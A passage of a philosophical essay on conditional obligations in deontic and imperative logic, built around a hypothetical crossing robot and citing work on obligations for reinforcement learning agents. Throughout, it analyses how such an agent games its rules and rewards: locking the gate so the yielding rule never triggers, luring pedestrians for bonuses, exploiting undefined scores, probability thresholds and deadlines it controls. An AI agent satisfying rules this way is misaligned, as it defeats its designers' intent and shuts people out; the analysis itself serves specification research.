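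"Given a fence, it ought to be white" and "given a pedestrian, the robot ought to wait" have the same logical form. Yet removing the fence is a duty, whereas the designer wants to prevent the robot from removing pedestrians. The difference must come from the ranking of worlds where the fence or pedestrian is absent.

### Where does the empty crossing rank?

The possible outcomes of a trip fall into three kinds. In N no pedestrian is on the crossing, in Y there is a pedestrian and the robot yields, and in V there is a pedestrian and the robot drives through. The conditional obligation O(yield|pedestrian) is true if Y ranks above V. Because N has no pedestrian in it, this holds whether N ranks above Y, level with Y, between Y and V, level with V, or below V.

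What ought to be the case overall does depend on N, because it depends on the best worlds of all.

| Place of N | Best worlds | What follows | A case that fits this ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above Y | N | Nobody ought to be on the crossing | A white fence where there should be none |
| Level with Y | N and Y | People may be on the crossing or not | A promise that nobody had to make |
| Below Y | Y | Somebody ought to be on the crossing | A wedding that a guest ought to attend |

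If N ranks above Y, the rule for the crossing becomes like the rule for the fence. Van Fraassen discusses a similar case, in which we ought to help a man who has been robbed, although it would have been better to prevent the robbery. The robot's payoffs from the first section produce this ranking. A trip with nobody on the crossing earns 10, a trip with a wait earns 9, and a large enough penalty puts driving through last. The logic does not require locking, because people might stay away anyway. But it permits locking, which is the surest way to bring about what ought to be the case.

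If N ranks below Y, there ought to be a pedestrian, so the robot has a reason to lure people. The bonus of 2 for each yield had this effect, because a trip with a wait was then worth 11. Some duties work this way. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, discusses Michael Zimmerman's example of a man invited to his former girlfriend's wedding. It is best if he goes and behaves well, next best if he declines, and worst if he goes and misbehaves. He therefore seems to have a duty to accept, which brings about the situation in which he must behave.

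Zimmerman adds that the man would misbehave if he went, although he could easily behave. Possibilists hold that he should still accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists deny this, because accepting would lead to the worst outcome. Standard deontic logic supports the possibilists, since it allows the inference from "he ought to accept and behave" to "he ought to accept". For a robot that could yield but would drive through, the possibilist answer is to leave the gate open. This is dangerous if the designer knows what the robot will do, so the designer has a reason to rank the robot's options by their likely results.

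If N and Y tie, the ranking leaves people free to cross or not. This comes closest to what the designer wants, since an empty crossing is no better or worse than a busy one. But the worlds with a locked gate belong to N, so they are also among the best worlds. The robot would therefore break no obligation by locking the gate, though it might have no motive to do so.

The designer wants to allow the crossing to be either empty or occupied, but forbid the robot to lock the gate. Allowing both outcomes requires worlds where the crossing is empty (N) and worlds where it is occupied (Y) to share the top rank. Forbidding the robot to lock the gate requires at least some N-worlds to rank lower. A ranking that treats all N-worlds alike cannot do both, so it cannot express "do not interfere with whether people cross".

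Standard deontic logic has the same difficulty with duties to stay out of other people's business. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jane Doe must not bring it about that your child is disciplined, and must not bring it about that your child is not disciplined, because the decision is yours. Let p now mean that the child is disciplined. The formulas ¬Op and ¬O¬p only deny that either result is obligatory, which leaves Jane free to interfere. The formulas O¬p and O¬¬p make both results obligatory, which is a contradiction, and neither pair refers to what Jane does.

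### Splitting the empty crossing

The repair is to divide N in two. In one part the gate is open and nobody came, and in the other the robot locked the gate. Suppose the designer ranks "nobody came" level with Y, "gate locked" below both, and V at the bottom. Then:

- given a pedestrian, the robot ought to yield, because Y ranks above V;
- the crossing may be empty or occupied, because there are best worlds of each kind;
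- the gate ought to be open, because it is open in all the best worlds.

A robot that locks the gate still complies with the conditional obligation but now violates the obligation to leave the gate open, much as the inland owner with the white fence keeps one rule while breaking another. The conditional obligation has not changed. In effect, a second prohibition rules out the lock, and the designer had to think of it and put it into the ranking.

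Placing "gate locked" above V also gives the right answer for a robot whose brakes have failed. If it cannot yield and someone will step onto the crossing unless the gate is shut, the only possible outcomes are "gate locked" and V, so the robot ought to lock the gate. But this works only if the condition includes the fact that someone will come. If the condition includes only the failed brakes, "nobody came" is still possible and ranks highest, so it follows that the robot ought to leave the gate open, even though someone would almost always come at some point in a day of ten trips.

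Van Fraassen anticipates this problem. He asks whether gambling would be the most moral pursuit if a big win could pay for great philanthropy, and answers that the value assigned to an outcome must reflect its likelihood. A gambler who loses his wages has wronged his dependants even if he would have spent all his winnings on them. For the robot, this means comparing the expected results of locking and not locking. A ranking of individual worlds is not enough for that, because it includes neither probabilities nor the size of the differences in value.

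The split must also cover methods other than the lock. The horn would still be acceptable if the worlds in which it scares people away counted as "nobody came". To handle music, the designer would also have to divide Y into worlds where people came of their own accord and worlds where the robot attracted them. A robot might also find a method the designer never considered, such as putting up a false "closed" sign.

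A more general approach is to divide the worlds by whether the robot caused people to be present or absent. This requires a logic of action with a symbol for "the robot brings it about that", which can also express Jane Doe's duty to bring about neither result. But this division has the same drawback as a plain ban on changing how many people come, because it groups a footbridge with the lock. To permit the footbridge, the designer must divide the worlds again, by whether people could still get to the other side. The logic can represent any of these distinctions, but someone has to supply them first.

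### Do richer systems avoid the problem?

The argument so far assumes that any two worlds are comparable, meaning that one is better or they tie. Prakken and Sergot drop this assumption as too strong. Suppose N and Y are not comparable, perhaps because a pedestrian's freedom to cross and a robot's punctuality have no common measure. On Prakken and Sergot's definition, the worlds that matter are those for which no other world is better. N and Y both qualify as long as Y is still better than V, so the robot may lock the gate, just as it may when N and Y tie.

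Another possibility is to limit obligations to what the agent controls. Van der Torre (1997) describes such a view, which he calls deontic choice, in *Reasoning about Obligations*. On this view, an obligation that p compares situations where p is true with situations where it is false, and an agent who can choose between them must choose one where p is true. This helps with a robot that has no lock, horn or music, because it has no choice about whether people come, and ranking N above Y does not require it to do anything. Once the robot has a lock, it has a choice, and all three cases in the table return. Declaring that pedestrians are outside the robot's control when they are not would not help either. It would remove the robot's duty to lock the gate without giving it a duty to leave the gate open.

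Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, restrict the order in which one may apply rules of inference. Their system blocks the step from "nobody ought to be on the crossing" to "given a pedestrian, the robot ought to drive through", which removes one absurdity of standard deontic logic. But it relies on a ranking of worlds, so the designer must still decide where N belongs. They also distinguish contrary-to-duty obligations, whose condition is incompatible with fulfilling some other duty, from according-to-duty obligations, whose condition implies that the agent has fulfilled one. By these definitions, the same sentence about yielding is contrary-to-duty if N ranks above Y, according-to-duty if Y ranks above N, and neither if they tie, even though the sentence does not mention the ranking.

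José Carmo and Andrew Jones took a different approach in a series of systems published between 1997 and 2022. They specify directly which sets of worlds are obligatory in each context, and use axioms to connect the contexts. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen 2026) proves that when the number of worlds is finite, the strongest version of the 1997 system allows only three cases: there are no obligations, no world is forbidden, or exactly one world is forbidden. If V is the only forbidden world, the robot must yield to a pedestrian and may lock the gate. The repair is impossible because it needs at least two forbidden worlds, one with a locked gate and one in which the robot drives through. This counts against that version of the system more than against the repair, since few real codes of conduct forbid only one outcome.

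Carmo and Jones later weakened the axioms, but Kjos-Hanssen finds an anomaly in their latest system as well. If a student who gets an A or a B ought to get the A, and a student who gets a C or a D ought to get the C, then the axioms imply that a student who gets a B, C or D ought to get the C, although a B is better. The same reasoning applies to a robot whose options, from best to worst, are yielding, locking the gate, swerving into a wall and driving through. By the axioms, a robot that can no longer yield ought to swerve into the wall, even if it could still lock the gate and hurt nobody.

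The repair also depends on when one applies it. In the semantics of Hansson and Lewis, O(p|p) is always true, because the best worlds where p holds are worlds where p holds. Combined with the inference Parent describes, this makes whatever is settled obligatory. Carmo and Jones object that a prohibition on dogs would then lapse as soon as it was settled that there was a dog. Parent replies that this is harmless, since there is no point in calling something obligatory or forbidden when nobody can change it.

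That reply is reasonable for an agent deciding what to do next, but less so for someone judging what the agent has already done. Once the robot welds the gate shut, it is settled that the gate is closed, so the obligation to leave it open disappears and the closed gate becomes obligatory. An inspector who evaluated the rule only at the end of the day would find the robot in compliance. To find the violation, the inspector must evaluate the rule at the moment before the welding, when the robot could still have left the gate open.

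## Is a rule obeyed if its trigger never occurs?

Theories of commands differ on whether an agent obeys a rule whose trigger never occurs. A rule written as a material conditional counts as kept if nobody comes to the crossing. Several logicians hold that the robot has then neither kept nor broken the rule. On this view an empty crossing doesn't count as a success, but the robot still has no reason to leave the gate open.

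### Satisfied, violated and avoided

*New Foundations for Imperative Logic I* (Vranas, 2008) sets out a logic of prescriptions, which are what commands, requests and instructions express. For example, you satisfy the request "If you love me, kiss me" if you love the speaker and kiss them, and you violate it if you love them and don't kiss them. If you don't love them, you avoid the request, whether or not you kiss them.

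Formally, a prescription is an ordered pair of a satisfaction proposition and a violation proposition, which cannot both be true. An agent avoids the prescription when both are false. Let p again stand for "someone is on the crossing" and q for "the robot waits". The crossing rule is then ⟨p∧q, p∧¬q⟩, and the robot avoids it whenever p is false. The unconditional command "wait" is ⟨q, ¬q⟩, which nobody can avoid because either q or ¬q must be true. Avoidance in this sense need not be deliberate. The robot also avoids its rule on every trip when nobody happens to come.

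Vranas supports the third value by comparing commands with bets and promises. Someone who bets that the material conditional "if he proposes, you will marry him" is true wins if he never proposes. But someone who bets that you will marry him, with the bet taking effect only if he proposes, neither wins nor loses in that case. Similarly, if you promise to marry him if he proposes, and he never does, you neither keep nor break your promise.

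The third value also captures the direction of a rule. Vranas contrasts "if it rains at noon, close the window at noon" with "if you don't close the window at noon, let it not rain at noon". An open window in the rain violates both. But closing the window in the rain satisfies only the first, and leaving it open on a dry day satisfies only the second. The crossing allows a similar pair:

- The waiting rule: if someone is on the crossing, wait.
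- The clearing rule: if you do not wait, let nobody be on the crossing.

A robot violates both rules if it drives through while someone is on the crossing. Over ten trips, a robot that yields satisfies the waiting rule five times on average and the clearing rule the other five times, when the crossing is empty. A robot that locks the gate satisfies the clearing rule all ten times and never satisfies the waiting rule. Neither robot violates either rule, so a designer who counts only violations has not specified which rule the robot should follow.

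*Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* (Hansen 2007) gives an example of what goes wrong when a logic ignores the direction of a conditional command. Suppose you are told to show your driving licence if the police stop you. If this is treated as a command to make the material conditional true, then when you cannot show a licence, you must see to it that the police do not stop you. Drivers do not usually control the police, but the same problem affects actions people do control. If you must wear your best suit when it is dry and a raincoat when it rains, it follows that you ought to wear a raincoat when your suit is in the laundry, whatever the weather.

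The inference about the licence has the same form as the argument that a robot ought to lock the gate to keep people off the crossing if it is not going to wait. That conclusion is right for a robot whose brakes have failed, but the reason is the danger to pedestrians rather than the form of the rule.

### Four accounts of an empty crossing

Hansen separates a command's condition from its demand. A command is triggered if the known facts entail its condition. The agent has satisfied it if the facts also entail that the demand is met, and violated it if they entail that the demand is not met. Only triggered commands create obligations. Hansen cites Greenspan's remark that obligations seem to arise only when it is too late to prevent their conditions. This fits the earlier point that the robot's duty stays conditional while it can still lock the gate.

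"Untriggered" is a broader category than "avoided". If the known facts at the start of a trip don't settle whether anyone will come, the crossing rule is untriggered. For Vranas, the rule's value depends on what actually happens, so the robot avoids the rule only if nobody comes.

Separating the condition from the demand does not keep out the inference about the licence for good. It returns if a logic allows two natural kinds of reasoning together. One is reasoning by cases, which accepts a conclusion if it follows in every possible case. The other combines the demands of the triggered commands with all the facts of each case. Suppose the robot will not wait:

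1. If someone is on the crossing, the rule is triggered and demands that the robot wait. This contradicts the supposition, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that nobody is on the crossing.
2. If nobody is on the crossing, it follows trivially that nobody is.
3. The conclusion follows in both cases, so given that the robot will not wait, nobody ought to be on the crossing.

Hansen proves that this combination always yields the same obligations as the material conditional, and concludes that a logician apparently has to choose between the two kinds of reasoning.

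Fine, in *Compliance and Command III*, holds that what complies with a conditional command is a plan, which assigns an action to every situation. The plan of taking an umbrella in the rain complies with "take an umbrella if it rains", and the plan of not taking one in the rain contravenes it. A simpler theory would judge acts in each situation separately, so that doing nothing complies when it is dry. Fine rejects it because of pairs of instructions like these:

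- Either take an umbrella if it rains and a parasol if it is sunny, or wear a coat if it rains and a hat if it is sunny.
- Either take an umbrella if it rains and wear a hat if it is sunny, or wear a coat if it rains and take a parasol if it is sunny.

In any given weather, the same acts comply with both instructions. But the instructions require different preparations, so someone who packs only an umbrella and a parasol is ready for the first but not the second. The difference appears only in a plan that covers both kinds of weather.

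Fine holds that a command most immediately requires readiness to act. A robot behind a locked gate complies with the rule if it plans to wait for anyone who appears, and contravenes it if it plans to drive through. For Vranas, both robots merely avoid the rule. A robot's policy is roughly a plan in Fine's sense, so an inspector could check it by reading the program or by putting a dummy on the crossing. This would expose a reckless robot before it met anyone. But the robot that locks the gate in the running example would yield to anyone who got through, so its plan complies as fully as the plan of the robot that leaves the gate open.

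In *Trivalent Semantics for Conditional Obligations* (DEON 2025), Égré, Rossi and Sprenger allow statements about obligations to be void, meaning neither true nor false. "If someone is on the crossing, the robot ought to wait" is void when nobody is on the crossing. When someone is there, it has the same value as "the robot ought to wait", judged given that someone is there. Like Vranas, they draw an analogy with bets that are called off when their condition isn't met, but they apply the third value to the claim that the robot has a conditional duty, whereas Vranas applies it to the command.

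Under their theory, a person accepts a statement if it is not false in any situation compatible with what the person knows. Void statements meet this condition. If everyone knows that the gate is locked, they can accept both "if someone is on the crossing, the robot ought to wait" and "if someone is on the crossing, the robot ought to drive through". Neither statement is true, but the theory gives no reason to reject the second.

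Contradictory commands can give an agent an extra motive to remove the trigger. *Imperatives, Logic of* (Vranas 2010) classifies "if you sing, dance" and "if you sing, don't dance" as only conditionally inconsistent. Anyone who sings must violate one of them, but one can "comply" with both by not singing. A robot ordered both to wait for pedestrians and not to wait for them could likewise avoid all violations by locking the gate.

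| Account | What the verdict applies to | Gate locked | Gate open, nobody comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vranas | The command | Avoided | Avoided |
| Hansen | The command, given the known facts | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Fine | The robot's plan | Complies if the plan is to wait | Complies if the plan is to wait |
| Égré and colleagues | The statement of the obligation | Void | Void |

None of the four accounts distinguishes a locked gate from an open one that nobody used. Vranas's system accepts any pair of incompatible propositions as a prescription, so a designer can draw the distinction there by adding "the robot locked the gate" to the violation proposition. This amounts to a second prohibition, as the same change did in the ranking of worlds.

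### Dummett's coat

The philosopher Michael Dummett rejected the third value in his paper "Truth" (1959). In Dummett's example, as Vranas describes it, a person who has been told "if you go out, wear your coat" cannot find the coat and stays in to comply. Dummett held that this person has obeyed the command, and that the comparison with a conditional bet fails whenever the agent can make the condition true or false. He also thought the command was the same as "don't go out without wearing your coat", which a person satisfies by staying in.

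Vranas replies that the person has complied only in the sense of not violating the command, which is different from satisfying it. The commands "don't go out without wearing your coat" and "if you go out, wear your coat" also seem to differ. Someone who puts on a coat and stays in has satisfied the first, but it seems wrong to say that they have satisfied the second. Dummett could be right about the coat without refuting Vranas, who needs only some conditional commands to be neither satisfied nor violated.

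The first reply is partly a matter of words, and it overlooks that the command guided the person in Dummett's example, who stays in because of it. If the speaker wanted to keep them from catching cold, staying in serves that purpose too. But suppose a shopkeeper tells an assistant to greet any customer who comes in, and the assistant locks the door because of that command. The command has the same form, yet few people would call this obedience. The difference is that the shopkeeper wants customers, whereas Dummett's speaker probably doesn't mind whether the other person goes out.

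Dummett is right that control matters. A void bet is usually fair to both sides because neither controls whether the condition holds. A gambler who can cancel a race whenever her horse looks beaten has a much better bet, and a robot with a key to the gate is in a similar position.

Dummett also argued that the distinction between satisfying and avoiding a command is "void of significance" even when the agent has no control over the condition, because either way the agent deserves no punishment and has no right to a reward. Vranas answers with the window example, in which two plainly different commands are violated in the same cases. Dummett's argument also assumes that nobody rewards satisfaction, but the designer of a learning agent can choose to reward it.

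### Two ways to comply with a rational requirement

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about rationality. If you believe it is raining, you ought to believe it is precipitating, because rain obviously entails precipitation. *Normative Requirements and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* discusses how to interpret requirements like this one.

The narrow-scope reading is like p→Oq, on which, where p entails q, you ought to believe q if you believe p. But every proposition entails itself, so anyone who believes that it is raining would be obliged to believe it, however foolish the belief. John Broome therefore proposed a wide-scope reading, like O(p→q), on which you ought to be such that, if you believe p, you believe q. You can comply with this either by adding the second belief or by dropping the first.

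Niko Kolodny objected that the two ways are not equivalent. He held that a person can satisfy such a requirement only by reasoning from the content of one attitude to another. Someone who believes that it is raining can reason from that to the belief that it is precipitating, but someone who lacks the belief that it is precipitating has no belief from which to reason to giving up the belief that it is raining. They could start from the thought "I do not believe that it is precipitating", but a person can lack a belief without noticing.

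One possible reply is that Broome meant more than an ordinary material conditional. He described it as a material conditional "with determination added, from left to right". This determination might supply the missing direction, but he said little about what it is.

Another reply is that dropping the first belief is sometimes the better response. The paper describes someone who hasn't yet opened their eyes in the morning and believes it is raining only because they feel gloomy. That person should arguably give up the belief instead of adding another. Both responses can count as compliance even when the evidence makes one better. Similarly, an owner who is not allowed to have a fence does better to take it down than to paint it white.

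The paper argues for a special operator for conditional obligation, like O(q|p). Suppose Mary and John both believe without good reason that it is raining, and only Mary also believes that it is precipitating. Both are at fault, but Mary is at least consistent. The operator is meant to capture this difference without implying that either of them ought to believe that it is precipitating. Using it requires giving up modus ponens for conditionals of this kind, which is the rule that lets one infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q".

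Kolodny's objection suggests a stricter test for the crossing: the robot complies only if it responds to a pedestrian. A robot that locks the gate fails this test, but so does one that leaves the gate unlocked on a trip when nobody comes. The test shows that locking the gate is not the required response, but not that it is wrong. In the case of belief, evidence about the weather can settle whether to keep the first belief, but nothing comparable in the crossing rule settles whether people should be able to cross.

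### Scoring the three values

The three values affect what a robot does only after the designer turns them into a score. The table shows two possible scores and the expected counts over ten trips.

| What the robot does | Satisfied | Violated | Avoided | Satisfied minus violated | Share of triggered cases satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives through | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 0% |
| Yields | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
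| Sounds the horn | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 100% |
| Locks the gate | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Undefined |
| Lures people | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

If the agent minimises violations, every option except driving through ties, so it chooses locking, which has the lowest cost. If it instead maximises the number of times the rule is satisfied minus the number of times it is violated, it chooses luring, which produces a pedestrian on every trip.

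Locking leaves no triggered cases, so the share of them satisfied is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the designer's software records this as 100%, locking scores the same as yielding. If it records 0%, locking scores lower, but the horn still scores 100% over a long period, even though it scares away four out of five people.

The points awarded for satisfied and avoided trips cannot by themselves make yielding score higher than both locking and luring. If a satisfied trip earns s points and an avoided trip earns a, yielding earns 5s + 5a, locking 10a and luring 10s, so yielding always falls exactly halfway between the other two. It can be the best option only because of what the acts themselves subtract from the robot's payoff. With the payoffs from the first section and a large enough penalty for violations, yielding wins if a satisfied trip earns between 0.6 and 1.2 points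 more than an avoided one. Below that range the robot locks the gate, and above it the robot lures people.

The designer can widen the range by scoring whole days instead of trips. Vranas proposes that an agent violates a combination of commands if it violates at least one of them, avoids the combination if it avoids all of them, and otherwise satisfies it. If the day's rule combines the rules for the ten trips, a robot that yields satisfies it except on the one day in 1,024 when nobody comes, while a robot that locks the gate never satisfies it. With a bonus of 10 for each day the rule is satisfied, yielding earns about 105, the horn 103.5, luring 99 and locking 98, while driving through earns at most 100. Luring makes the bonus slightly more likely than yielding does, but it would earn more overall only if the bonus exceeded 6,144.

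This works only because the robot must decide before the first trip whether to lock the gate. A robot that could lock the gate at any time would wait for the first pedestrian, which satisfies the day's rule if it commits no violations afterwards. That pedestrian arrives on about the second trip on average. The robot would then expect four more waits at a cost of 1 each, and could avoid them all by locking the gate at a cost of 2.

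## What does refraining require?

To refrain from an act, an agent must have an opportunity to do it. A robot behind a locked gate that keeps pedestrians out doesn't refrain from driving through them, because there are none to drive through. Logicians who study action have made this idea precise, and their definitions distinguish a crossing that the robot emptied from one that nobody happened to use. It is harder to use these definitions to justify leaving the gate open.

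### Four acts and their opportunities

In *Norm and Action* (1963), von Wright rebuilt deontic logic on a theory of what agents do. His chapter *Act and Ability* describes acting as interfering with the course of nature, either by bringing about a change that would not have happened by itself or by preventing one that would have. This gives four elementary acts for any state of affairs p. In the table, p is "the gate is open", d stands for doing, and T means "and then", so d(pT¬p) is the act of closing the gate.

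| Act | Example | When there is an opportunity | Result of forbearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing p: d(¬pTp) | Opening the gate | It is closed and would stay closed | It stays closed |
| Destroying p: d(pT¬p) | Closing the gate | It is open and would stay open | It stays open |
| Preserving p: d(pTp) | Holding the gate open | It is open but would swing shut | It swings shut |
| Suppressing p: d(¬pT¬p) | Holding the gate shut | It is closed but would swing open | It swings open |

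An agent's opportunity to act depends both on the present state and on what would happen without the agent. For example, an agent cannot open a gate that is already open, or one that a spring is pulling open anyway.

Von Wright defines forbearing as not doing something that one can do on that occasion. Someone in a room where the window is already open does not forbear to open it, because they cannot open it. Similarly, a robot that yields forbears from driving through a pedestrian on an average of five trips out of ten, while a robot that locks the gate never forbears from doing so.

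This is the weakest of several senses that von Wright distinguishes. Even a failed attempt counts as forbearing in this sense, so a robot that drives at a pedestrian and stalls has forborne to hit the pedestrian. In the stronger senses, the agent also knows of the opportunity, decides against taking it, or resists a temptation to take it. A designer would want at least the sense that involves a decision.

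Von Wright also distinguishes hindering from disabling. Hindering someone makes an act impossible for them on one occasion, whereas disabling them destroys the ability itself, as an injury may. The lock hinders the pedestrians from crossing and the robot from driving through them, but it disables neither.

### Rules with a hidden condition

Dropping the "if" and writing "never drive through a pedestrian" does not remove the trigger. *The Analysis of Norms*, another chapter of von Wright's book, explains that every rule about an act has a condition of application, which includes whatever must be true for there to be an opportunity for the act. An order to shut a window, for example, applies only when the window is open. Von Wright calls a rule categorical if it has no further condition, and hypothetical if it has one, as in "shut the window if it starts raining". In his chapter on hypothetical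 norms, he shows that one can rewrite any categorical rule as a hypothetical one whose condition is the opportunity for the act.

"If someone is on the crossing, wait" is hypothetical, because the robot can wait whether or not anyone is there. "Never drive through a pedestrian" is categorical, but the robot can break it only when there is a pedestrian. Locking the gate removes the condition under which each rule applies.

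### Seeing to it that something happens

These definitions treat one act at a time. Connecting the lock in the morning with the empty crossing in the afternoon requires a way to represent successive choices. Stit logic, short for "sees to it that", represents them with a tree. A moment is a point in the tree where an agent may have a choice, and a history is one complete path through the tree. A choice is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has made it. The agent selects the set, and nature and other agents determine which history in it occurs.

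In Brian Chellas's version, an agent sees to it that A if A holds in every history that the agent's choice leaves open. By this definition, agents see to things they could not have changed, such as the truths of arithmetic. The deliberative version therefore also requires that A was not already settled, meaning that A is false in at least one history through the same moment.

Refraining can mean seeing to it that one does not see to it that A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* compares this analysis with von Wright's, on which an agent refrains from doing something when they can do it but don't. The two are provably equivalent in the framework of John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001).

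### The crossing as a tree

The crossing can be modeled as a decision tree with two choices. Before any trips, the robot locks the gate or leaves it open. If people come, the robot then decides how to treat everyone who comes that day. Suppose each violation subtracts 10 points. The payoffs are given below, and those for days when people come are averages.

| History | What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
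| h1 | The robot locks the gate, and nobody comes | 98 |
| h2 | The robot leaves the gate open, and nobody comes all day | 100 |
| h3 | The robot leaves the gate open, people come, and it yields | About 95 |
| h4 | The robot leaves the gate open, people come, and it drives through | About 50 |

The robot's choices are {h1} and {h2, h3, h4} at the first moment, and {h3} and {h4} at the second. The deliberative operator gives these verdicts:

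| What the robot does | Does it see to it that it drives through nobody? | Does it refrain from driving through someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Locks the gate | Yes | No |
| Leaves the gate open | No | No |
| Yields when people come | Yes | Yes |
| Drives past the locked gate | No | No |
| Drives over an open crossing that nobody is using | No | No |

This version gives the right results at the later moments. Only the robot that yields counts as refraining. The robot driving past its locked gate does not, because by then it is settled that it will not drive through anyone. Chellas's version would count that robot as refraining too.

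The logic also distinguishes cases by who emptied the crossing. In h1 the robot sees to it that nobody comes, but in h2 it does not, because people could still come with the gate open. A ranking of worlds needs this distinction but cannot supply it by itself. However, a prohibition on seeing to it that nobody comes would not cover the horn, because the horn does not guarantee an empty crossing. To include the horn, the designer would have to refer to probabilities, for example by forbidding the robot to see to it that the crossing has at least a 90% chance of being empty on a trip.

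The gap is at the first moment, when a duty to refrain whenever there is an opportunity does not yet apply. If the robot locks the gate then, the duty never will apply. A duty to see to it that one does not drive through anyone is worse. If the robot must fulfill that duty by its choice at the first moment, it has to lock the gate, because leaving the gate open does not guarantee that the robot will yield later.

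### What the robot ought to do

Horty derives obligations from the values of histories. Roughly, one choice dominates another if its outcomes are at least as good whatever else happens, and sometimes better. An agent ought to see to it that A if every undominated choice guarantees A. At the second moment, yielding dominates driving through, so the robot ought to yield. At the first moment, neither choice dominates, because leaving the gate open is better than locking it if nobody comes and worse if people do. It therefore doesn't follow that the robot ought to lock the gate, or that it ought to leave it open.

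*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) replaces dominance with expected value. The value of a choice is then its average result if the agent makes the best choices afterwards, and the agent ought to do whatever its best choices guarantee. This gives definite answers more often, but here the answer is wrong because the values omit any loss for shutting people out. Leaving the gate open is worth 95 and locking it 98, so the robot ought to lock it. If the values included a loss of more than 0.6 for each person shut out, the robot ought to leave it open.

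Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also define obligations for whole strategies, which assign an action to each moment. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A if every optimal strategy ensures A. This removes the odd result that only a lock can guarantee safety, since the strategy "leave the gate open, then yield" guarantees it too. But "lock the gate, then yield" also guarantees safety, and so does "lock the gate, then drive through anyone who appears". The last strategy counts as safe because the definition covers only histories that can occur under it, and nobody appears when the gate is locked.

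### Checking obligations by computer

The strategic version suits reinforcement learning because trained agents follow policies. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next and the rewards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turn such a process into a tree by treating each visit to a state as a moment and each possible run as a history. To check an obligation, their program finds the best policy, deletes every action the policy does not take, and tests whether what remains satisfies the formula. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions, each check took about 25 seconds or less on an ordinary computer.

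A second program changes a policy that fails the check. In the main example, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high winds and ought to avoid a playground with probability at least 0.75. The policy with the highest expected reward, 142, almost always crosses the playground. A method that improved reward and compliance together made avoidance almost certain but cut the reward to just under 110. Another method improved compliance when the probability was below 0.75 and reward otherwise. It kept the probability near the threshold and the reward at almost 120.

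One of their experiments, run on 24 randomly generated grids, used a shield, a program that blocks any action that would violate the obligation. Agents that trained behind the shield and pursued only reward did not learn to avoid the forbidden squares. When the shield was removed, their average probability of complying was below 0.2. The shield had prevented violations during training, so the agents' clean record was no evidence that they would refrain.

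In another experiment, a drone can satisfy a conditional obligation by making its condition false. The drone may fly over the playground if it also visits a checkpoint where someone inspects its cargo. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat this as a choice between avoiding the playground and visiting the checkpoint. They compute a policy for each and keep the one with the higher value. Avoidance wins, with almost 120 against less than 40. Nobody would object, since the designer wants the drone to stay away from the playground. The same procedure would handle "if someone is on the crossing, wait" by comparing a policy that waits with one that keeps people off the crossing.

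The thresholds in this experiment create another loophole. As written, the formula requires visiting the checkpoint only if the probability of flying over the playground is at least 0.75, so a drone that flew over it 74% of the time and never visited the checkpoint would comply. Like the robot with the horn, the drone could avoid the requirement by making the trigger less frequent.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from a policy that satisfies the obligation and improve it one state at a time, considering only actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough. They prove that the process ends at a policy that no permitted change in a single state can improve, though it may not be the best policy overall. In a four-state example the algorithm found the best policy, worth 71.05, but in a six-state example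 it stopped at a policy worth 26.03 when 78.71 was possible. Adding random changes helped it move past such policies, but on a harder constraint it reached the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

A better search makes the robot's behavior at the crossing worse. Suppose the constraint is that the robot never drives through anyone, and the algorithm starts from the honest policy, worth 95. At the first state, locking the gate also satisfies the constraint and raises the value to 98 if the algorithm hardly discounts later rewards, so the algorithm replaces the honest policy with the lock.

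A designer can exclude the lock with a second constraint, such as a probability of at least 0.99 that someone crosses safely during the day. That probability is 0.999 if the robot yields, but only 0.65 if it uses the horn and 0 if it locks the gate. Luring also meets the constraint but earns only 89, so the best permitted policy is to yield. Unlike a bonus for each yield, the constraint doesn't reward the robot for attracting more people than it needs. As with the bonus for whole days, though, a robot that could lock the gate at any time could do so after the first person had crossed and still comply. And if bad weather cut the chance of a pedestrian to 0.3 per trip, the probability of a safe crossing would be only 0.97 even with the gate open, so the robot would have to lure people to comply.

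### Protecting the opportunity

A more direct repair is a duty to protect the pedestrians' opportunity to cross, which the lock removes. If the duty instead protected the robot's opportunity to yield, the robot would have to keep people on the crossing, because that opportunity ends when a pedestrian reaches the other side.

Von Wright's four acts give two ways to write such a duty. A duty to preserve the open gate applies only when the gate would otherwise close, so it requires the robot to hold the gate open against the wind but does not apply on a calm day. A duty to forbear from destroying the gate's open state applies on a calm day and forbids the robot from locking the gate, but it lets the robot allow the wind to blow the gate shut. A designer who wants people to be able to cross in any weather needs both duties.

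Either duty depends on an opportunity, which the robot can also remove. If the robot fits a spring that pulls the gate shut, the gate closes by itself from then on, and closing it is no longer something anyone does. The prohibition must already apply when the robot fits the spring, and it must count fitting the spring as a way of closing the gate.

A ban on hindering pedestrians is broader. It covers the lock and the spring, but it permits a footbridge if the protected act is getting to the other side. It also lets the robot sound its horn to warn someone about a truck. The ban doesn't cover using the horn to scare people off, because frightened people can still cross. Unless the designer adds an exception, it forbids a robot with failed brakes from locking the gate.

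### Deadlines

A deadline can allow an inspector to check whether an agent has met its duty to protect the opportunity. *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) studies obligations to meet one condition before another becomes true. For example, a rule might require that the gate has been open for an hour by noon. If the robot locks the gate at dawn and leaves it locked, it violates the rule at noon, whether or not anyone wanted to cross.

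If the deadline is noon, the robot cannot stop it from arriving. But if the deadline were an event the robot controlled, such as its own report to the depot, it could keep the gate locked and never report. If no possible history contains the deadline, the obligations to open the gate before it and to keep the gate locked until then both hold vacuously.

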